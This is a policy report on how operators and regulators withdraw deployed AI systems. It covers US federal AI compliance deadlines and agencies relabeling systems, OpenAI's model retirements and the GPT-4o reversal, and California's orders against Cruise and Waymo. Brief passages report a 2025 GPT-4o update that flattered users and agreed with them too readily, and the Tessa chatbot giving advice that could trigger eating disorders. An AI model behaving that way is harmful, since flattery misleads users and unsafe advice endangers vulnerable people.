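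A decommissioning fund could move a system toward the middle column. If the hospital set aside $50,000 a year, it would have $150,000 after three years, enough to pay two extra nurses at $100,000 a year each for nine months while the others regained their skills. The benefits agency would need much more money, and also time. If retraining caseworkers takes a year, an agency that has to stop at a 5% error rate should start preparing well before then, perhaps at 4%. Otherwise, it will face the same choice at the limit as the agency whose new software didn't work in May.

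## The US federal deadlines to make AI systems compliant or stop using them

The US government has twice set a deadline for federal agencies to make their AI systems compliant or stop using them. In March 2024, it gave agencies until December 1 to put safeguards on AI that affects people's rights or safety. Most of the systems got an extension. A new administration then replaced the rule and set a second deadline of April 3, 2026. The two deadlines are the most direct test so far of whether operators honor withdrawal criteria for AI, because they covered hundreds of systems and most agencies had to publish lists of the AI systems they used.

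### The first rule

The first deadline comes from *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), memo M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House budget office and also sets rules for how agencies manage technology. The memo applied to AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting rights or safety. It exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems.

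Every covered system needed nine safeguards. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone who hadn't helped develop it review the results. The agency then had to monitor the system, review its risks at least once a year, reduce any new ones, train staff, keep human oversight of important decisions, and describe the system publicly. AI that affected rights needed six more safeguards, such as checking for discrimination, telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and giving them a way to appeal.

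Most of these are procedures. An agency had to show that a system's benefits outweighed its risks, but M-24-10 set no error rate that would fail a system. It also required agencies to stop using AI whose risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and couldn't be reduced enough, but let each agency decide what level was acceptable.

An agency could keep a non-compliant system in three ways. It could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year if it explained why it could not comply and how it would limit the risks in the meantime. OMB said it would not renew extensions. The agency's chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. Or the officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a system the memo presumed to be covered did not meet the definition.

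Under M-24-10, the default was to stop using a covered system that did not comply, but the system would keep running on December 2 unless someone at the agency switched it off. The memo did tell agencies to enforce the safeguards through existing processes where possible, such as the authorization that a federal computer system needs to operate. An agency that made this authorization depend on the AI safeguards would have had something close to an expiring license.

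### Most systems got up to another year

By December 16, 2024, agencies had reported 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety. OMB had extended the deadline for 206 of them, or 91%, according to the *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the government's summary of the agencies' reports. The summary doesn't report how many systems agencies had switched off, or whether the other 21 uses were compliant, waived or not yet running. In *AI in Action* (2025), Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

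The 91% leaves out the Justice Department, which reported late. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) included 37 agencies on December 17. By January 23, 2025, OMB had added four more, including Justice with 124 covered uses, which brought the total number of covered uses to 351. The updated inventory page doesn't give a new number of extensions. The overall share was 59% if OMB extended none of Justice's uses and 94% if it extended all of them.

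The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 145 covered uses, more than any other agency. Only 21 of the original 227 did not receive an extension, so at least 124 of the VA's uses must have received one.

When OMB decided on extensions, it considered the agency's reasons for missing the deadline, its plan to comply, and the risk of interrupting critical government services if the AI had to go offline. M-24-10 had asked for only the first two in a request, although it did tell agencies to avoid disrupting essential functions when they shut a system down. California kept Diablo Canyon open for much the same reason. The government didn't say how many of the AI extensions depended on the risk of interrupting services.

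Martorana reported that by then agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These were also two of the safeguards for which agencies most often requested more time. Nearly half of the uses affecting rights had a way for people to appeal or opt out.

These figures are compatible with a 91% extension rate because a system needed every safeguard that applied to it. If each of the 15 safeguards for a rights-affecting system independently had an 85% chance of being ready, about 9% of systems would have all 15. The true share would be higher because gaps probably cluster, since an agency that neglects one safeguard is likely to neglect others. Even so, many nearly compliant systems will fail a long checklist, and officials will be reluctant to switch off a medical tool just because one review is late.

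OMB postponed the first deadline once before it took effect. The draft had set it at August 1, 2024. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to public comments, explains that OMB added 120 days because many people had called the original date too aggressive.

### A second rule before the extensions ran out

The extensions would have expired by December 1, 2025. On April 3 of that year, President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The new memo gave agencies another 365 days. A noncompliant system with an extension could therefore keep running for 16 months after the first deadline without breaking either rule.

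OMB did not renew the extensions, as it had promised, but only because it had replaced the rule that allowed them. It is unknown whether agencies would have stopped using the systems that still didn't comply in December 2025.

The new memo merged the two categories of covered AI into one, "high-impact" AI, and changed several of the ways to keep a system.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
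| Safeguards | Nine, plus six for AI affecting rights | Seven |
| Extensions | Up to one year, with no renewal | None |
| Waivers | Granted by the chief AI officer | Granted by the chief AI officer |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deciding that a presumed use isn't covered | The chief AI officer decides after a risk assessment and tells OMB within 30 days | Another official can decide in writing, and OMB can ask to see the decision |

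M-25-21 is looser than the memo it replaced in almost every respect except extensions, where it is stricter. It dropped the separate duties to tell people about adverse decisions and to let them opt out of AI. Agencies must still "safely discontinue" high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting the criterion before it was met was evasion. The people who replaced the rule had not written the first one, and they replaced it as part of a wider change in AI policy after an election. They also kept the shutoff, though they could have abolished it. But the new administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and the four months it added beyond the last extension helped agencies that hadn't finished.

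### What agencies did in April 2026

FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, contacted 28 agencies around the second deadline. The results, published in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, ranged from full compliance to no response.

The VA had the most to do and reported the most progress. It filled in all nine compliance fields in its inventory for 90 high-impact uses already in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the safeguards aren't yet due.

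The Labor Department came closest to saying it had obeyed the shutoff rule. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had "paused or discontinued" any use that didn't meet federal standards, but didn't say how many. Labor had reported two covered uses in its 2024 inventory, but its next inventory didn't identify risk levels, so outsiders can't work out how many it stopped. The updated version of that inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

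NASA likewise said that it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements and that it had proper safeguards on its single high-impact use. But its inventory showed that this use still lacked an independent review and that NASA was still developing a way to monitor it. The State Department said it hadn't decommissioned anything, although its inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired. The General Services Administration also said it hadn't needed to end any use, but its inventory didn't identify which uses were high-impact.

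The Energy Department had two deployed high-impact uses, the Microsoft AI products Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and it relabeled both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements, and the agency said only that it would take any necessary corrective action.

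These relabelings may have been right. The rule was hardly meant for an assistant that drafts emails, and records management sounds harmless. But the agencies had themselves classified the systems as high-impact, and they changed the label around the date when it would have required them to act.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

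### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, many of them in immigration enforcement. It published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version.

The department had mostly filled in the safeguard sections, but that doesn't show whether the safeguards were in place on April 3. If they weren't, the department should have stopped using those systems until they were, and nothing in the inventory indicates that it did.

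The Department of Homeland Security had retired four uses, three of them high-impact. The best known was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It scored people with pending immigration cases who were not in ICE detention from one to five, with a higher score indicating that a person was more likely to disappear. The other two high-impact uses were an ICE tool that screened job applicants' resumes, deployed only in January 2026, and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water.

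ICE didn't explain why it retired the Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score hadn't helped the agency as intended. ICE might also have had less use for such a score when it was detaining more people, or found the safeguards too much trouble. The retirement honored the criterion only if ICE retired the score because the safeguards were missing. Even then, it may have come late, since the inventories show only that it happened between January and July.

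Other changes let systems continue under different labels. Since September 2025, ICE had been operating a tool that captures and analyzes license plates. The July inventory listed it as a pilot again, and ICE had deleted every entry about the tool's safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress". M-25-21 exempts pilots only if they are limited in scale and duration, and the inventory doesn't show whether ICE had reduced its use of the tool.

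Customs and Border Protection relabeled a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard information it had already published. Homeland Security also relabeled a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that the database works as an advanced search tool and isn't the principal basis for any decision. The department changed one system to high-impact, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

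The January inventory also listed ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, though it had been in use since June 2025. An outsider who checked the inventory in April would have thought the shutoff rule didn't apply to the tool.

| Outcome | Reported cases | What the record doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards completed | 90 uses at the VA | How well the safeguards work |
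| Still incomplete and in use | One use at the EPA | Why the agency didn't stop |
| Paused or discontinued | An unstated number at Labor | Which systems, and whether any have restarted |
| Retired | One high-impact use at State and three at Homeland Security, including the Hurricane Score | Why, and on what date |
| Retired or moved back before deployment | Four uses at the VA | How many staff actually stopped using |
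| Returned to pilot | ICE's license plate tool | Whether ICE uses it any less |
| Relabeled as not high-impact | Two uses at Energy, one at the EPA and at least two at Homeland Security | Whether anything about their use changed |
| Waived | One safeguard for a document search tool at Energy | Why a tool that Energy calls not high-impact needed a waiver |
| Reported late | Homeland Security's high-impact uses | What safeguards they had from April to July |
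| Removed from the list without explanation | AskTSA, which sorted customer questions for TSA staff | Whether it still runs |

The inventories can't be used to calculate a proper completion rate. They are self-reported and inconsistent, and some agencies don't give each use a permanent identifier, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out. A renamed system can therefore look like one system ending and another beginning.

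### Relabeling and return to pilot

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 agency compliance plans, none of which reported an approved waiver. The Department of Energy's waiver was one of the few to appear in the 2026 inventories.

This is probably because the alternatives are much easier. The chief AI officer has to approve a waiver personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Another official can relabel a system by writing down why it isn't high-impact. As in the earlier arithmetic on waivers, an operator will tend to choose the easiest way to keep its system. Agencies are also supposed to publish a reason for each relabeling, but Customs and Border Protection didn't.

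Relabeling usually depends on the phrase "principal basis". If a model flags a benefits claim as suspicious and a caseworker then rejects it, the agency can argue that the caseworker made the decision and the model only informed it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

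M-24-10 used the same phrase, so this loophole predates the Trump administration's memo, M-25-21. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

Across the government, agencies classified 110 AI uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, or roughly 430 of the 3,611 uses that Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports. Agencies therefore exempted about one presumed high-impact use for every four they labeled high-impact.

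The share of uses in the riskier category fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. Part of the drop came from NASA, which had begun listing hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the share still fell from about 17% to between 13% and 14%. The rest could reflect relabeling, a different definition or a real shift toward office chatbots. Health and Human Services stands out because it listed only two high-impact uses out of nearly 450 and had demoted several that it previously considered significant, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

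In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that AI used in employment decisions is high-impact, but OPM reasoned that the AI isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind its output before adopting it. OPM's chief information officer said the advice was for "overly cautious" agencies.

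ICE had classified its resume screener as high-impact before retiring it. Under the new advice, an agency could probably keep a similar tool without the safeguards, as long as someone properly reviewed each recommendation.

That condition is hard to meet with fewer staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an agency exempts a system because a person reviews its output, and that person then leaves or only has time to click "approve", the system becomes high-impact again, and someone has to notice and change the label back.

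### Failed shutoff or successful deadline?

The rule did little to make agencies stop using AI systems. OMB extended the first deadline for at least 59% of the covered uses, and possibly for 94%. For the second deadline, the reports name only four high-impact uses that agencies retired, plus some or all of the VA's four and an unknown number at Labor. No agency publicly said it retired a named system because safeguards were missing.

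Agencies also retire AI systems for ordinary reasons. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or roughly 325, were already retired. A few retirements around April 2026 could easily have happened without a deadline.

The rule did better at getting agencies to adopt safeguards. The VA needed extensions for at least 124 uses in 2024, and in 2026 it reported that the safeguards were complete for 90 deployed uses. That is a large change, even though these aren't necessarily the same systems and the second list of safeguards was shorter. More than 80% of uses had impact assessments in December 2024, which also suggests that agencies worked quickly after M-24-10 came out, though some may have done similar reviews before.

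Supporters of forced review would expect this pattern, in which the operator improves the system to avoid losing it. However, the evidence of improvement comes mostly from forms the operators filled in themselves. According to FedScoop, Friedler complained that the VA's entries in the 2025 inventory gave less detail about protecting veterans than the previous year's. The VA may have kept the protections and stopped describing them, but outsiders can't check.

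It is also unclear whether the threat of a shutoff produced the effort. Agencies had to publish inventories and answer to OMB anyway, and after 2024 they had good reason to think that OMB would rather grant more time than interrupt a service. If the publication requirement prompted most of the effort, a rule without a shutoff might have achieved nearly as much. The VA's four withdrawn uses are some evidence that the threat mattered, since the VA could have left them running with blank fields, as other agencies did.

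Agencies mostly followed the first deadline, because the rule let systems keep running under an extension, but they mostly didn't stop the systems that missed it. They followed the second deadline less well, because M-25-21 offers no extensions. Unless they had waivers, the EPA's incomplete system and any Homeland Security system still without its safeguards should have stopped on April 3.

### Who could enforce the deadline

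When OMB drafted the first rule, one commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB replied that its authority came from the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act, and its longstanding authority over how agencies manage information technology. As OMB described them, one of these laws directs it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the other lets it address concerns about privacy and the protection of government data, but neither mentions switching systems off. An agency that wanted to keep a system had little reason to dispute OMB's authority, since asking for an extension or changing a label was much easier.

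Other commenters wanted penalties and suggested that OMB use its main source of power by approving an agency's budget only if the agency complied. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and didn't think it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to these consequences. Neither memo sets a penalty for missing the deadline. In the earlier examples of end dates, programs tended to continue for as long as they were funded, and M-25-21 doesn't stop payments for a non-compliant system.

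Within each agency, the chief AI officer oversees compliance, grants waivers and certifies pilots. In M-25-21, OMB also makes this officer responsible for promoting AI and asks each agency to choose one who will "champion" its AI goals. The person who decides whether a system must stop therefore also has the job of getting more AI into use. OMB has a similar conflict because it sets the deadline while pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

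People affected by a system have little power over it. M-25-21 states that it doesn't create rights for the public, so someone with a high Hurricane Score probably couldn't have sued over a missing safeguard. Reporters and advocacy groups can compare versions of the inventories, which is how most of the 2026 changes became known, but they see only what agencies choose to publish.

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies, can check for AI uses that agencies haven't reported. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) said the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI. The SBA had listed no high-impact uses in April. The inspector general found an AI pilot that checks pandemic loans for fraud, which was missing from the SBA's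 inventory, and thought it was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

The managers may have a second defense, because a limited pilot can be exempt from the safeguards even if it is high-impact. In January the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it announced that it was expanding its work with the company. The inspector general made six recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact AI, but did not recommend that the SBA stop using the tool. The SBA accepted all six.

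## Why deployed AI systems have been withdrawn so far

Few federal agencies switched off AI systems because a deadline required it, but operators have withdrawn many systems for other reasons. Developers retire old models on dates they choose. Owners withdraw systems that have hurt people, usually after a public campaign, and regulators sometimes order a system withdrawn. These withdrawals differ in who wants them and who loses from them.

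### OpenAI's retirement dates

OpenAI announces a shutdown date for each old model, so outsiders can often tell whether the date moved. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page covers models that other companies use through its API, the interface that connects their software to OpenAI's, but not the ChatGPT app. On August 3, 2026, the page listed 21 notices whose shutdown dates had passed, the earliest from June 2022. In six of them, OpenAI seems to have postponed the shutdown of at least one model. The other 15 show no sign of a change, and OpenAI canceled none of the 21.

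| Notice | Model | First date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | code-davinci-002, for writing code | March 23, 2023 | January 4, 2024 | 9 months |
| June 2023 | gpt-4-0314, an early GPT-4 | September 13, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 30 months |
| November 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 13, 2024 | September 13, 2024 | 3 months |
| June 2025 | A GPT-4o model for live speech | September 2025 | October 10, 2025 | 1 month |
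| June 2025 | A GPT-4o audio model | September 2025 | October 10, 2025 | 1 month |
| September 2025 | Several later speech and audio models | March 2026 | May 7, 2026 | 2 months |

The evidence is firmer for some of these than for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry* reports that OpenAI extended gpt-4-0314 and two other models in 2023 after customers complained. Portkey's *OpenAI Model Deprecation Guide* gives the earlier date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and code-davinci-002 appears in two notices with different dates. For the 2025 notices, the first date comes from OpenAI's promise of removal in three or six months, so OpenAI may have postponed those shutdowns or may just have counted loosely.

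On these figures, OpenAI kept its original date in 71% of notices and eventually withdrew the models in all of them. Counting by model would raise the on-time share, because one notice from July 2023 covered nearly 30 models that were all retired on the same day. Five more notices had shutdown dates between August and October 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of those models and services as upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they were shut down on time.

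The page shows only current dates, so a date that was extended without a record elsewhere looks as if it was kept. A listed date also doesn't prove that the model stopped then. In April 2025, someone on the OpenAI Developer Forum asked why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 still worked seven months after its final date. The August 2026 page lists a speech model from March 2025 as shut down that July, but the November page gives its shutdown date as January 2027. If the November page is right, a seventh notice should be counted among those whose dates moved. A model can also stop before its listed date. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the same forum, a developer pointed out that OpenAI had scheduled an October 2026 shutdown for a model it had already turned off in March.

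A model can remain in use after OpenAI withdraws it. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Microsoft sells the same models through its Azure cloud service and sets its own retirement dates. In 2024, Portkey gave July 5 as Azure's date for two models that OpenAI planned to retire no earlier than June 13.

### GPT-4o

This count excludes OpenAI's best-known reversal because it happened in ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model for most users. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice. ChatGPT automatically moved old conversations to the nearest GPT-5 model.

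Many users were upset. Some had relied on GPT-4o for creative work or role-play and found GPT-5 colder. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Four days later, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Some people also had reasons to want GPT-4o withdrawn. Days before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison quotes this admission and cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, who points out that people who rely on a chatbot for personal advice may be better off with a more careful one, but can also suffer if the one they use disappears without warning. The users most attached to the system may therefore include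 some of those it serves worst, so protest is a poor guide to whether a withdrawal was right.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time OpenAI kept to its date for most users, but business and education customers could still use the model in customized chatbots until April 3 (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

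Altman's remark about usage was close to a condition trigger, but it named no threshold. OpenAI could therefore decide when to withdraw GPT-4o and what level of use was low enough at the same time. It also influenced usage by making GPT-5 the default and requiring users to select GPT-4o from a menu. Only paying subscribers got that choice back in August 2025, so measuring GPT-4o's use as a share of all ChatGPT users would understate its popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI didn't specify which users it had counted. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If only half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 350,000 people.

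Fifteen days was also too short to count as "plenty of notice", although subscribers had known since August that OpenAI was keeping the model under review. The February removal probably went more smoothly because people had had six months to try the alternatives.

Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer than consumers did. OpenAI removed one ChatGPT version of the model from the API on February 17, 2026, as planned, but other versions stayed available. The last two are due to be removed on January 14, 2027, some 17 months after OpenAI first withdrew the model from consumers. OpenAI could reverse that first withdrawal within a day in 2025 because it was only partial. The company was still running the model for developers, so it only had to restore a menu option.

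### Do the dates hold because retirement suits the maker?

Retiring an old model saves OpenAI the cost of running it. It also lets the company concentrate on the models most people use, as OpenAI explained in its GPT-4o announcement. OpenAI keeps much of the revenue, because it recommends one of its own models as the replacement for nearly every model it retires.

Customers often want to keep the old models. In 2026, users on the OpenAI Developer Forum pleaded to save particular voices, and one worried that losing an image model would change the look of a game. OpenAI was due to shut down that model, gpt-image-1, in October, and by November it had dropped off the list of upcoming shutdowns. So had the video model Sora 2, for which OpenAI had offered no replacement. A lack of substitutes kept the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant open, but it seems to matter less when the operator doesn't have to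 supply one.

OpenAI's minimum notice periods are a better test of whether it honors its commitments, because meeting them means paying to keep old models running. Generally available models get at least six months' notice and specialized ones at least three, while preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would leave the API, half the stated minimum for generally available models. The page cites no safety or compliance reason. One developer complained on the forum in a post titled "without required notice".

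OpenAI also rewrote part of the policy. In August 2026, the three-month minimum notice period applied to specialized variants of its main models. By November, OpenAI had added image generation models to that category. On November 10, it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2, which it had recommended that summer as the replacement for several older image models. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the policy before or after deciding to retire gpt-image-2, but the effect was the same as rewriting a criterion just before it applies.

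OpenAI has kept most of its retirement dates but has been less strict about a promise to keep models running. This is what one would expect if it keeps the dates because they suit it, but the notice periods are too small and recent a sample to prove that. The shutdown of Sora 2, which had no recommended successor, might have been a harder test, but the shutdown date alone doesn't show whether the model was profitable.

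Scheduled retirement shows that an operator can withdraw a model used by thousands of companies with little disruption, if they have notice and another model to switch to. Withdrawals under a safety criterion could use the same arrangements, but would need an enforcer to supply the motive that OpenAI already has for scheduled retirements.

### A flattering update and an eating disorder chatbot

Operators can act quickly when a system embarrasses them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI had set no limit on flattery in advance. It later admitted that its release checks hadn't tested for flattery, and that it had released the update even though some testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. The rollback was easy because the previous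 version was still available and nobody depended on the new one yet.

The best collection of withdrawals after harm is *The Fall of an Algorithm*, which examines 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas such as policing, welfare, hiring and health care. In 24 of them, at least one organization had abandoned the system, and in the other 16 it was still in use. The researchers divide a typical campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some campaigns skip a few.

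Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot went through most of these stages. The city began sending police to predicted crime hotspots in February 2017 without telling residents. Residents could have learned of it in October 2018, when the university researchers involved published a paper (discovery). Students then requested public records to find out how the program worked (diagnosis). In June 2020 they held online teach-ins and circulated a petition that gathered about 3,600 signatures (dissemination). The city replied that the pilot had ended (dialogue), and in September the council banned predictive policing (decision and death). The campaign clearly helped bring about the ban, but it is less clear whether it ended the pilot, since the city might already have stopped it.

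Other campaigns took days. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association fired its helpline staff and planned to direct people to Tessa, a chatbot it had run for over a year. An activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as to count calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice president of the association accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

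### What sped up or blocked these campaigns

Tessa had several of the features that *The Fall of an Algorithm* associates with quick withdrawal. People used the chatbot directly, so they knew it existed and could see what it did. Anyone could test it and share the result, and little else depended on it. Algorithms that officials use to judge other people, as ICE did with its now retired Hurricane Score, tended to last longer because those people often didn't know about them.

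Public notice and access for outside testers helped critics. Missouri published its plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care before putting it into use. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients and found that many would lose care. The state then dropped the plan. In Jordan, the government wouldn't reveal all the factors that its algorithm used to allocate cash aid. After complaints, it changed what the algorithm predicted but kept using it.

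Press coverage often ended a stalemate over whether to withdraw a system. Oregon had spent four years trying out a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press reported on racial bias in similar tools. Within about two weeks, the state decided to stop using it. Critics were also more successful when they knew an algorithm's purpose, such as raising rents or cutting care, because they could object to that purpose as well as to the algorithm's errors.

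Dependence on AI systems slowed their withdrawal. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to find another way to assess people, which included training human assessors. *The Fall of an Algorithm* recommends planning and budgeting for a backup in advance, and O'Brien and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI developers.

Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily. When an owner refused, critics needed a court or a legislature to force the withdrawal. Court cases took years, and in Idaho, lawyers for people with disabilities spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that had cut care budgets. New laws that banned a kind of system outright worked faster and cost less than lawsuits under existing laws.

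Visible users can speed up a system's withdrawal, but they can also reverse it. GPT-4o's users were numerous, vocal and well placed to embarrass the company, and they got the system restored. *The Fall of an Algorithm* would have missed this, because it examined only campaigns to abandon an algorithm.

### Why 24 out of 40 isn't a rate

The 60% success rate among these campaigns doesn't apply to harmful AI systems in general. The researchers drew cases from research articles, incident databases, experts and web searches, then chose 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct events. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. That is a sensible way to learn how campaigns work, but it leaves out harmful systems that nobody noticed and overrepresents those that made the news.

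The cases also mix different outcomes. Some owners, such as Missouri, gave up before deployment. PredPol, a predictive policing product that dozens of US police departments used, counts as abandoned because some of them dropped it. The sample also includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which is classed as repaired because Epic overhauled it after outside researchers exposed its flaws and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients.

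Neither the paper nor its list of cases describes a withdrawal criterion that an owner had set in advance. The nearest example is the Los Angeles police department's contract with PredPol, which the department didn't renew in 2019. A contract that lapses unless renewed works like a withdrawal date set in advance, but there is no sign that either side had agreed on a result that would end it. The researchers didn't systematically record whether owners had set criteria, so they may have missed a few. But if criteria had often decided these outcomes, somebody would probably have cited one during 40 public arguments over whether to keep a system.

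Without a criterion set in advance, critics had to discover the system, gather evidence, attract attention and persuade the owner that the harm was serious enough to justify withdrawal. A rule requiring the owner to publish error rates and stop using the system above a set level would have shortened most of those steps. It wouldn't have helped where people objected to the system's purpose, since people who object to surveillance may object just as much to a more accurate surveillance tool.

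### California's orders to Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can take driverless cars off the road without the operator's consent, and it has done so to both of the best-known robotaxi companies.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a human driver. Cruise could still test with a human driver on board. The DMV found that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also said Cruise hadn't initially shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

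Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. It never resumed driverless service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. A California State Assembly document with data to late 2025 describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides because its cars had trouble with construction zones (SFist, 2026). In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and later in the year it returned to freeways. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

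On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that an incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

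The DMV acted under existing standards that gave it a lot of discretion. It may revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", and the rules don't define the second term, according to Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog. Neither standard sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of entries into construction zones. The rules also allow the DMV to act but don't require it to, so they aren't a full withdrawal criterion.

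Because the DMV had discretion, it could respond to a danger that a simple performance threshold would have missed. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a rule withdrawing robotaxis that injure people more often than humans do wouldn't have applied, even though the cars were entering construction zones. But Waymo couldn't know in advance when its permit was at risk, and the public couldn't tell whether the DMV should have stepped in sooner. A condition attached to Waymo's return to freeways could have settled both questions by specifying what would happen if its cars entered a closed work zone again.

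The permit made the order easy to enforce. California DMV regulations bar companies from deploying driverless cars on public roads without a permit, so any Waymo freeway trip after November 11 would have been illegal. Federal agencies with noncompliant AI faced no comparable cutoff. The DMV also doesn't run the cars, so it loses no fares when they stop.

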